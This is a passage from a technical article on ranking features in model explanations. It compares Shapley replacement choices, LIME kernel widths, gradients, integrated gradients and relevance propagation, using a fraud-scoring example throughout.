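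The choice of replacement can change whether features appear to raise or lower a prediction. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most under conditional replacement and lowered it the most under marginal replacement.

The conditional distribution used for replacement is also hard to estimate. One method in the 2019 paper weights each training row by how close it is to the instance on the known features, then takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. If only a few rows get substantial weight, the estimate is noisy, but if all rows get nearly equal weight, it approaches the marginal average. Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, model the dependence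 more flexibly by building the joint distribution from two-variable pieces. They keep the conditional definition and still describe marginal replacement as naive when features are dependent.

### Impossible inputs

Marginal replacement runs the model on inputs that could never occur, a serious objection that Janzing and colleagues do not address. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, credit Frye and colleagues with the point that these "impossible data points" lie outside the data. Fixed replacement has the same weakness. In the bank's data, no payment combines a familiar location with a new device, yet location's loss of 6 comes entirely from such a payment.

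A second fraud model shows why this matters:

g = 6·x₁ + 4·min(1, 2·x₃) + x₄.

The model g gives the same score as f to every payment in the bank's data, because location and device are always equal there. But setting device to 0 lowers f's score by 6 points and leaves g's unchanged. If the bank had trained its model on this data, it would have had no reason to get f rather than g, and device could have ended up first or last in the ranking by accident. Conditional replacement gives each feature the same score in both models because it only uses inputs that occur in the data.

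The two models still differ. A customer who paid abroad from a familiar device would trigger an alert under g but not under f. Conditional replacement can't reveal this difference, so someone who wants to know how the system will treat that customer needs a method that tests unusual inputs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one example of each purpose. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This largely follows from the design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change produced by setting that feature to its average. This is still the relevant test for an applicant who wants to know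 which inputs would change the bank's answer, provided that the applicant can change one input without affecting others.

A gene-discovery experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model, which tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group, was fitted to the data, and the genes were ranked by average absolute score. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did, because it gave credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones. Marginal scores could also spread credit in this way when the sparse model was replaced with a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, so the marginal ranking's weakness came partly from the sparse model.

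Conditional scores also depend on which features an analyst includes in the explanation. In the same paper, a model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Adding body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the explanation gave it a positive share and reduced the relative importance of the other features. As with race and zip code, this can expose a proxy, but it means the ranking is no longer a property of the model alone.

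Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement in principle. They argue that it is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets one interpret scores as the information each feature carries. That is a good reason to use it for questions about information, but the example of the copied feature is still a strong argument for marginal replacement when the question is which inputs the model responds to.

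Scoring dependent features as a group avoids much of the conflict. Aas and colleagues cluster correlated features and add up their Shapley values, and they note that a group can belong in the top ten even if none of its members does. In the fraud example, location and device treated as a single feature have a loss of 5.94 to 6 under every replacement in the table and a gain of 6 when added to an input of zeros, so the pair ranks first each time. With absent features set to 0, the three losses are 6, 4 and 1, which sum to 11 as completeness requires. However, the ranking no longer compares location with device.

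### Scores without artificial inputs

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define feature attribution so that a score is valid only if the method computes it from an unmodified data set drawn from the same distribution as the instance. This excludes the usual sampling version of SHAP, which mixes values from the instance with values from other rows. The definition allows retraining the model on every subset of features, but that quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows.

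Their own method, DFAX, doesn't remove anything. It takes the classifier's predictions for a data set and compares how common the instance's value of a feature is in the predicted class and in all other classes:

I(x, s) = pₛ(x | predicted class) − pₛ(x | other classes),

where pₛ is the estimated density of feature s alone. The method needs no further access to the classifier, which helps when queries are expensive. Li and Ting report that it was more effective and faster than other methods that work with any model, in experiments on ten data sets.

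If we use proportions instead of densities, location and device each score 1 for the flagged payment, because both are 1 in every alert and 0 in every other payment. The amount and night-time each score 0 because they are equally common in both groups. These scores correctly describe what separates alerts from other payments in the bank's data, but they leave out the 5 points that the amount and night-time add to the model's score.

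Because DFAX looks at one feature at a time, it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose an alert fired when exactly one of two features was present, and each feature was present in half of all payments, independently of the other. Each would be equally common among alerts and non-alerts, so both would score 0, although together they determine the decision completely. DFAX would also give a copied feature the same score as the original, as conditional replacement does. Li and Ting accept that methods with artificial inputs serve a different purpose, which is to describe the model's behaviour over the whole input space, but they consider this of limited practical use. The customer with the familiar device abroad is a counterexample, since the bank's data contains no such payment and the two fraud models would treat it differently.

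## Fitting a simple model around the instance

Local surrogate methods fit a simple, usually linear, model that imitates the original model near the instance, and use each feature's coefficient as its score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Like the removal methods, LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model.

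### How LIME produces a ranking

1. Divide the instance into units that one can switch on or off, such as words, columns of a table or patches of an image (called superpixels).
2. Make altered copies of the instance by switching off random sets of units. A word that is off disappears from the text, and a superpixel that is off turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the instance.
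5. Fit a linear model with few nonzero coefficients to the weighted results.
6. Sort the features by their coefficients.

Write z for an altered copy and z′ for its pattern of ones (on) and zeros (off). LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the instance, and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity. In the original version, it allows at most K nonzero coefficients. The program picks K features with the Lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits those K by least squares. LIME therefore ranks only those K features.

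### The fraud alert at different widths

The flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1) has only 16 on/off patterns, so one can use them all instead of sampling. Suppose switching a feature off sets it to 0, D² is the number of features switched off, and there is no sparsity penalty.

Let r = exp(−1/σ²). A pattern with m features off has weight rᵐ. Divided by the total weight, this is the probability of the pattern if each feature were on, independently of the others, with probability

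q = 1/(1 + r) = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

For independent features, a least-squares coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For location, the amount and night-time terms cancel. The joint term averages 6q when location is on, because device is then on with probability q, and 0 when location is off. The same argument applies to device, so

w₁ = w₂ = 6q, w₃ = 4, w₄ = 1.

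Marichal and Mathonet (2010) prove the general rule in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. A feature's coefficient is the sum of contributions from the terms that contain that feature, and each contribution is the term's size multiplied by the probabilities that the term's other features are on.

| Kernel width σ | Location and device (each) | Amount | Night-time | Fit (R²) |
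|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.89 | 4 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 5.13 | 4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1.20 | 4.00 | 4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 3.66 | 4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Very wide | 3.00 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |

The ranking changes when 6q = 4, which means q = 2/3 and r = 1/2, so σ² = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. A narrower kernel ranks location and device first, and a wider one ranks the amount first.

As the kernel narrows, almost all the weight that doesn't go to the instance itself goes to patterns with one feature off, so the coefficients approach the losses from removing each feature alone, which are 6, 6, 4 and 1. A very wide kernel gives every pattern the same weight. Location then gets half of the 6 points, because device is off in half of the patterns where location is on. The four coefficients sum to between 11 and 17 depending on the kernel width, so they are not, in general, shares of the output.

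The chosen width defines what counts as "local", and in the table this choice changes which feature ranks first, even though the model and the payment are the same in every row. Neither the model nor the payment determines which width is correct.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME normally samples its patterns, so its coefficients vary somewhat between runs. As the number of samples grows, they approach fixed values, which mathematicians have derived for several versions of the method.

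*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME for tabular data. When the model being explained is linear, each coefficient in the fitted model is proportional to the original model's slope in that feature, and unused features get a coefficient of 0. However, the factor of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. In one example, the model was f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the data had eight further features that it didn't use. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was 0, the same as for the unused features.

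Different distances from the reference values could justify unequal scores for features with equal slopes, but they can't explain why x₂ disappears at one particular width. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients, yet the ranking orders features by exactly that.

For the default version of the program, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives an explicit limit for the explanations of any bounded model. If a model is a sum of parts, its explanation is the sum of the parts' explanations, and unused features still score 0. But for nonlinear models, a coefficient can change sign as the width changes. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) reports the same problem with words. In one document, "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default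 is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

### Very narrow kernels

A narrow kernel can leave a local explanation with no features to rank. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's classification of a wine. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

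In the fraud example, by contrast, the coefficients approach 6, 6, 4 and 1 as the kernel narrows. LIME's default program behaves differently because it adds a ridge penalty, which grows with the squared size of the coefficients. At a width of 0.1, a copy with one feature off has a weight of exp(−100), so ignoring it adds almost nothing to the weighted error, and the penalty pushes every coefficient to 0. Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients vanish in this limit even without a penalty, but this conflicts with their formula for linear models, which doesn't contain the width.

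Gaudel and colleagues say the problem arises because LIME ignores the width when it draws samples and uses it only to weight them afterwards. Their alternative, S-LIME, draws samples at the intended distance by fading features slightly instead of switching them off. Its coefficients approach the model's gradient as the width shrinks. For the flagged payment, the amount would then score 0 and rank last because its effect has saturated. For a random forest, every feature would score 0 because the output is flat between jumps.

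Leaving the width at its default is still a choice, and published accounts disagree about the default for tables. For d features, Gaudel and colleagues give it as 0.75, *Explaining the Explainer* as 0.75d, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* as √(0.75d) and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) as 0.75√d. With four features, these are 0.75, 3, 1.73 and 1.5. A width of 0.75 would put location and device at the top of the fraud ranking, while the other three would put the amount there.

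### What the fit says about the ranking

Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fit with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's weighted squared error to the weighted variation in the model's outputs. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches those outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. In the wine example, R² never exceeded about 0.6 at any width for the two wines whose curves Gaudel and colleagues plotted. With a fit that poor, the coefficients, and therefore the ranking, leave out much of what the model does near the instance.

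A good fit is harder to interpret. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains fault detection in energy systems, takes a high R² to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. This holds only within the neighbourhood that the kernel defines. In the fraud table, kernel widths of 0.75 and 1.5 give R² values of 0.94 and 0.84. Many readers would accept either value, but the two fits rank different features first.

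Each R² is computed with its own kernel's weights, so the higher value does not show that the narrower kernel is better. At a width of 0.75, the linear model is wrong by 4.4 points whenever location and device are both off, but this hardly lowers R² because those patterns have little weight. The linear model can also be wrong about the instance itself. With a very wide kernel, it predicts 9.5 for the flagged payment instead of 11.

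### Superpixels and bins

LIME scores whatever units the analyst or the program has chosen. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of dividing biological images into superpixels and found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the method. Quick-Shift, the method LIME relies on, agreed least with areas a human had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. This doesn't prove that Compact-Watershed describes the model better, since the model may not use the same areas a person would.

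*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic superpixels fail on noisy images, partly hidden objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and lets users draw their own. Region size probably matters too. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that a superpixel's LIME score is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients (covered in the next section). If every pixel contributed equally, doubling a region's size would roughly double its score.

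For tables, the default program sorts each numerical column into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. A feature counts as "on" if its value falls in the same bin as the instance's. Two payments in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. A small change that crosses a bin boundary can produce a different one. The program samples each column separately, so it tests combinations that never occur in the data.

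Garreau and von Luxburg show that, when the model being explained is linear, a feature's coefficient in the explanation is its slope in the model multiplied by the difference between the mean of the bin containing the instance and the average of the other bins' means. If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance has a value of 1, then with four bins the instance's bin has a mean of 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the instance falls in the middle bin, the difference is 0, and the feature drops out of the explanation whatever its slope. In their experiment with ten such features, changing from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

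### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features it used. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. Removing features greedily did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single feature often doesn't change the prediction.

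The researchers then tested whether explanations help people choose between models. Two classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on test data but relied on accidental clues such as the header word "Posting". The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, scored 88.6%. On a new set of web pages, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw six words of explanation for each of six documents and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The test had four versions, each with 100 participants. Participants were good at picking the better classifier in every version, and did better with LIME than with greedy removal.

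The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them, and none of the huskies did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning looked at ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs again.

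These experiments are good evidence that LIME can expose a feature that a model shouldn't be using, but they don't show whether it ranks features in the right order. The first experiment counted recovered features regardless of their rank, and a student could notice the snow whether it ranked first or third.

### Later versions

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly 50 variants of LIME. OptiLIME, for example, searches for a kernel width that balances fit against stability, and LIMEtree replaces the linear model with a regression tree. Kernel SHAP also fits a weighted linear model, but its weights are chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Knab and colleagues found that half of the variants had no available code and that many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to say which variant is best.

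There is no settled way to choose the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to German credit data with 20 features and found that small changes in the width could change the coefficients a lot. It also notes that the true local importance is unknown in practice, so there is nothing to tune the width against. Settings also differ widely between studies. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 samples and a width of 0.1, while the original program defaults to 5,000 samples and usually a much wider kernel. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report how they generated their samples, and the fraud alert example suggests that they should report the width too.

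Recent work has made more progress on the fit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the linear model with a nonlinear one and reports an average error 64.8% lower than LIME's, across widths from 0.1 to the default. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also uses a more flexible surrogate, but still lists the width as a setting that needs tuning.

However, a more flexible surrogate may no longer have one coefficient per feature. For the flagged payment, a surrogate with an added term for location and device together would reproduce all 16 outputs exactly, at any width. It would give 6 points to the pair, 4 to the amount and 1 to night-time, with no separate score for location or device.

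## Gradients and integrated gradients

S-LIME approximates the model's gradient by fitting a surrogate, but for a neural network one can compute the gradient directly. The gradient consists of one slope per feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, finds all the slopes in one backward pass, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features.

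Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient to explain a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations. Chemical groups called epoxides usually make a molecule mutagenic, and the gradient for epoxides was positive in almost all non-steroids but just below zero in almost all steroids. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect, but the method was not given that information.

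For the flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1), the gradient is (6, 6, 0, 1). Location has a slope of 6 because the device is already new, so a small drop in x₁ lowers the joint term at the full rate. The same holds for device. The amount's effect has saturated, so its slope is 0 and it ranks last, below night-time.

### Slopes and contributions

The amount's slope of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change in the amount, but not the 4 points that the amount adds compared with an amount of 0. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, but if the investor puts $20,000 into the first and $500 into the second, the contributions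 are $21,000 and $5,000, which reverses the ranking.

The gradient of a fraud score is useful to an analyst who wants to know which small changes to a payment would alter its score, but a customer who asks why the score was so high needs to know how much each feature contributed to it.

Baehrens and colleagues recognized that the gradient can be zero for a relevant feature. In their example, one class lies between two clusters of another, and the predicted probability of the middle class peaks at the center, where the gradient is zero. The second derivatives still show which feature matters there, but not the direction of its effect. They don't help where the function is flat, as it is for the amount, because the second derivative is also zero.

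Multiplying each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, gives something closer to a contribution. In a linear model, this "gradient times input" is exactly the feature's contribution relative to a reference of zero. A text model represents each word as a vector of numbers, so the word's score is the sum of each number times its slope. For text models, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes gradients as measuring sensitivity and gradient times input as measuring a word's effect on the prediction. In networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU function, max(0, z), gradient times input also gives the same scores as one of the propagation rules in the next section.

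However, gradient times input doesn't solve saturation. Every feature of the flagged payment equals 1, so the scores are still (6, 6, 0, 1). They sum to 13 instead of 11 because they count the joint term twice and leave out the amount. Black objects are also a problem, as they are when setting pixels to 0, because any feature whose value is 0 gets a score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball.

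### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Maps of an image classifier's gradient tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from one image to another that looked the same to a human, and found that the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages the gradients:

(1/n)·Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

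In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise of 10–20% of the input's range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The average slope over noisy copies is the slope of the average output, so SmoothGrad in effect ranks features by their effect on a smoothed version of the model.

The researchers judged the maps by eye, because no ground truth existed. On 200 random images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than the raw gradient's. This is weak evidence about the ranking because, as the paper acknowledges, the scattered dots in the raw gradient's maps may accurately show what the network does.

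A little noise doesn't fix saturation either. With noise at 20% of the range, few copies of the flagged payment have an amount below 0.5, and the amount's average slope is only about 0.05. The amount doesn't rank above night-time until the noise reaches about 43% of the range.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients to score image regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network produces coarse maps of where various patterns occur in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result can rank regions by their support for a class, but it is too coarse to rank pixels, and regions that count against the class all get 0.

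### Integrated gradients

Occlusion avoids saturation because it takes a large step instead of a tiny one. Ancona and colleagues show that an occlusion score equals the feature's value times its average slope as that feature alone moves from 0 to its actual value. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also averages slopes, but moves all the features together in a straight line from the reference x′ to the instance x:

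IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance it travels.

With an all-zero reference, the line to the flagged payment passes through the points (t, t, t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. Each feature changes by 1 along this line, so its score equals its average slope. The joint term is 6·max(0, 2t − 1), so the slopes for location and device are 0 until t = 1/2 and 6 afterwards, which gives each a score of 3. The slope for the amount is 8 until t = 1/2 and 0 afterwards, which gives a score of 4. The slope for night-time is 1 throughout. The scores are (3, 3, 4, 1), and the amount now ranks first.

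Now suppose the reference for the amount is 0.5, the average amount in the bank's data, while the other references stay at 0. The amount's term is flat from 0.5 to 1, so its average slope and its score are 0. The other scores don't change, because the amount doesn't interact with those features.

| Feature | Gradient | Integrated gradients, reference all 0 | Integrated gradients, amount's reference 0.5 |
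|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| New device | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Amount | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Night-time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 13 | 11 | 7 |

Both versions of integrated gradients are complete, meaning the attributions sum to the difference between the output on the instance and the output on the reference. The output is 11 on the instance, 0 on the all-zero reference and 4 on the other, so the attributions sum to 11 and 7.

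Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, the output changes at the rate

d/dt f(x′ + t(x − x′)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)·∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. The original paper required only that f be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is too weak and proved completeness under a stricter condition. The model must have a limit on how steeply its output can change, and it must have slopes at almost every point of the line itself. (Mixture-of-experts models can break completeness, as the section on text explains.)

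That second requirement can fail for ordinary networks. If a model returns max(x₁, x₂) and the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are tied at every point, so the slopes don't exist anywhere on the line. Near such a tie, a small change in the inputs can reverse the ranking. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and all of it to x₂ at (0.99, 1).

A program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total, but this check can miss a ranking error. With five points, the scores for the flagged payment are (3.6, 3.6, 3.2, 1), which sum to 11.4. That is within 4% of the correct total, 11, but location and device wrongly rank ahead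 of the amount. With 25 points, the order is correct.

### What the axioms single out

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, because they found that experiments couldn't separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of the altered data. Besides completeness, they used the following conditions:

- Sensitivity: if the instance and the reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. A companion condition gives a score of 0 to any feature that the model doesn't use.
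- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the instance and in the reference, they get equal scores.

The raw gradient fails the sensitivity condition, as the amount shows. Integrated gradients satisfies all of them.

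Any path from the reference to the instance, straight or not, gives its own attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues also made two stronger claims about these path methods, both of which turned out to be wrong. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the condition on unused features, and that the straight line is the only path that also respects symmetry.

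Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the mistake in the first part to a theorem borrowed from economics about people who share the cost of a project. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores must be possible, which also allows paths that double back.

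In the fraud model, one such path starts from zeros and raises location to 1, then device. It then lowers location to 0, then device, and finally raises both again in the original order. Along this path, location receives −6 from the joint term and device receives 12. These scores still sum to 6 and meet the other conditions in the claim, even though a foreign location never lowers the fraud score.

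Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the output never falls as features move from the reference towards the instance, no feature gets a negative score. The only methods left are averages over paths on which no feature ever reverses direction. For the flagged payment and an all-zero reference, these methods all give 4 to the amount and 1 to night-time. They can divide the other 6 points between location and device in any way, so the symmetry axiom is needed to give each of them 3.

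Lerma and Lucas showed that symmetry constrains the path only for features that share a starting value and an ending value, and that the path can curve otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, therefore added the condition that changing a feature's units, such as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change its score. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this condition and symmetry.

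That restriction to a single path excludes Shapley values, which average over many. The two methods can disagree considerably. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with a reference of zeros, integrated gradients gives x₁ a hundred times the score of x₂, because x₁ enters the product a hundred times, while Shapley values split the credit equally. For min(x₁, x₂) at the instance (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, the input that limits it, and Shapley values again split it. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective", and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best. The axioms are good reasons to reject the raw gradient as a measure of contribution, but they don't prove that the order given by integrated gradients is the right one. (An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods comes up in the section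 on what a reader may conclude.)

### Other paths

Much of the later work changes the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several examples, including Blur-IG, which moves between a blurred image and the original. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts its path to the model, favouring points where the slopes are small, and includes a proof that the method respects symmetry without following a straight line.

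The path determines how much credit each feature gets for the joint term in the fraud model. The term starts to grow when x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, and each feature then gets 6 points per unit it still has to move. If location moves first, it has already reached its final value by then, so it gets 0 and device gets 6.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested how much a different integration path reduces dependence on the reference. It compared methods on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a score that is higher when a ranking does well on both insertion and deletion tests.

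| Path | Black reference | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path's scores varied least across references. For the straight line, changing the reference from black to a blurred copy nearly doubled the score. The order of the methods also depended on the reference. The guided path came first with the average colour and last with the blurred copy. Similar scores across references don't show that a method ranked the features similarly, because two different rankings can do equally well on these tests.

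### Averaged references

Expected gradients draws many references from the data, computes integrated gradients from each, and averages the scores. Lundstrom and colleagues show that most of the axioms still hold, though completeness is now relative to the average output over the references.

With references drawn from the bank's data, the flagged payment's scores are (2.97, 2.97, 2, 0.5). The amount and night-time score the same as under marginal replacement. Location and device now share 5.94 points instead of getting 5.94 each, but still rank above the amount.

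Averaging avoids choosing a single reference payment, but someone still has to choose which payments to include. A bank could use all payments, only this customer's payments or only payments that raised no alert. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains tumour detection on microscope slides, draws its references only from slides without tumours. It reports that a zero vector used as a reference may carry an unintended meaning for the model, and that the data set's average favours the more common class.

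### Is the reference arbitrary?

The most serious objection to integrated gradients is that the user picks the reference, with no guidance from the model, and that choice can decide the ranking. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that the choice is "not a benign implementation detail". In the fraud example, if the reference amount r is below 0.5, the amount gets a score of 4 − 8r. It then ranks first if r is below 0.125, between device and night-time if r is between 0.125 and 0.375, and last if r is above 0.375.

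Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecule models, justifies its all-zero reference this way, since none of its networks detects a pattern there. This check is useful, but many inputs can pass it. The fraud model also outputs 0 for a payment with a foreign location and nothing else suspicious. From that reference, the feature scores are (0, 6, 4, 1), so device ranks first and location last. Sundararajan and colleagues were aware of this problem and also asked that the reference contain no signal, which rules out this payment. They suggested black for images, but then the pixels of black objects again get a score of 0.

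The reply to the objection is that every contribution is a comparison. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that an explicit reference "states the question being asked". "Why did this payment score higher than one with no suspicious features?" and "Why did it score higher than one with an average amount?" are both sensible questions with different answers. The same paper explains a model of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple set of chaotic equations, using the system's average state as the reference. All three variables appear unimportant near the centre of the system's range. A reader who doesn't know that the comparison is with the average state could easily mistake this for a fact about the model.

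This reply is convincing when someone has a comparison in mind. It is much weaker when the reference is a software default, because then nobody chose the comparison behind the ranking. The reference may also be a state that never occurs, which the geoscience paper describes as a possible problem for trained models. Trying several references is a partial safeguard. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used both a flat signal and random noise with the mean and variance of real recordings. The flat signal represents the absence of a recording, while the noise keeps the recording's general statistics but removes its patterns over time.

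In medicine, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a more specific comparison with a counterfactual, a version of the same input changed just enough to make the prediction neutral. Features that are the same in both versions score 0, so the ranking contains only what had to change. But there may be more than one counterfactual. For example, the flagged payment would raise no alert if it came from either a familiar location or a familiar device. Location gets all 6 points if the reference changes the location, and device gets all 6 if it changes the device.

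## Passing relevance back through the network

Relevance propagation works backwards through the steps inside a network, whereas integrated gradients ignores those steps and treats the network as a function. It treats the output as an amount of credit, called relevance, and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then among the neurons below those, until it reaches the input. A feature's score is the relevance it receives. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original method (LRP) to show which pixels an image classifier relied on.

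Each neuron j multiplies its inputs aᵢ by weights wᵢⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function such as ReLU. Input i thus contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum zⱼ = Σᵢzᵢⱼ + bⱼ. LRP's basic rule divides the neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ)·Rⱼ.

The guiding principle is conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output:

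f(x) = … = ΣⱼRⱼ = ΣᵢRᵢ.

Conservation of relevance resembles completeness, but it applies at every layer and involves no reference input. It doesn't determine the scores by itself. Bach and colleagues point out that dividing a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions conserves relevance but gives every feature the same sign as the output, including features that contributed in the opposite direction. They therefore describe LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy.

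| Rule | Share of Rⱼ that goes to input i |
|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ |
| Epsilon | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) |
| Gamma | (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ·zⱼ⁺) |
| Positive-only | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ |

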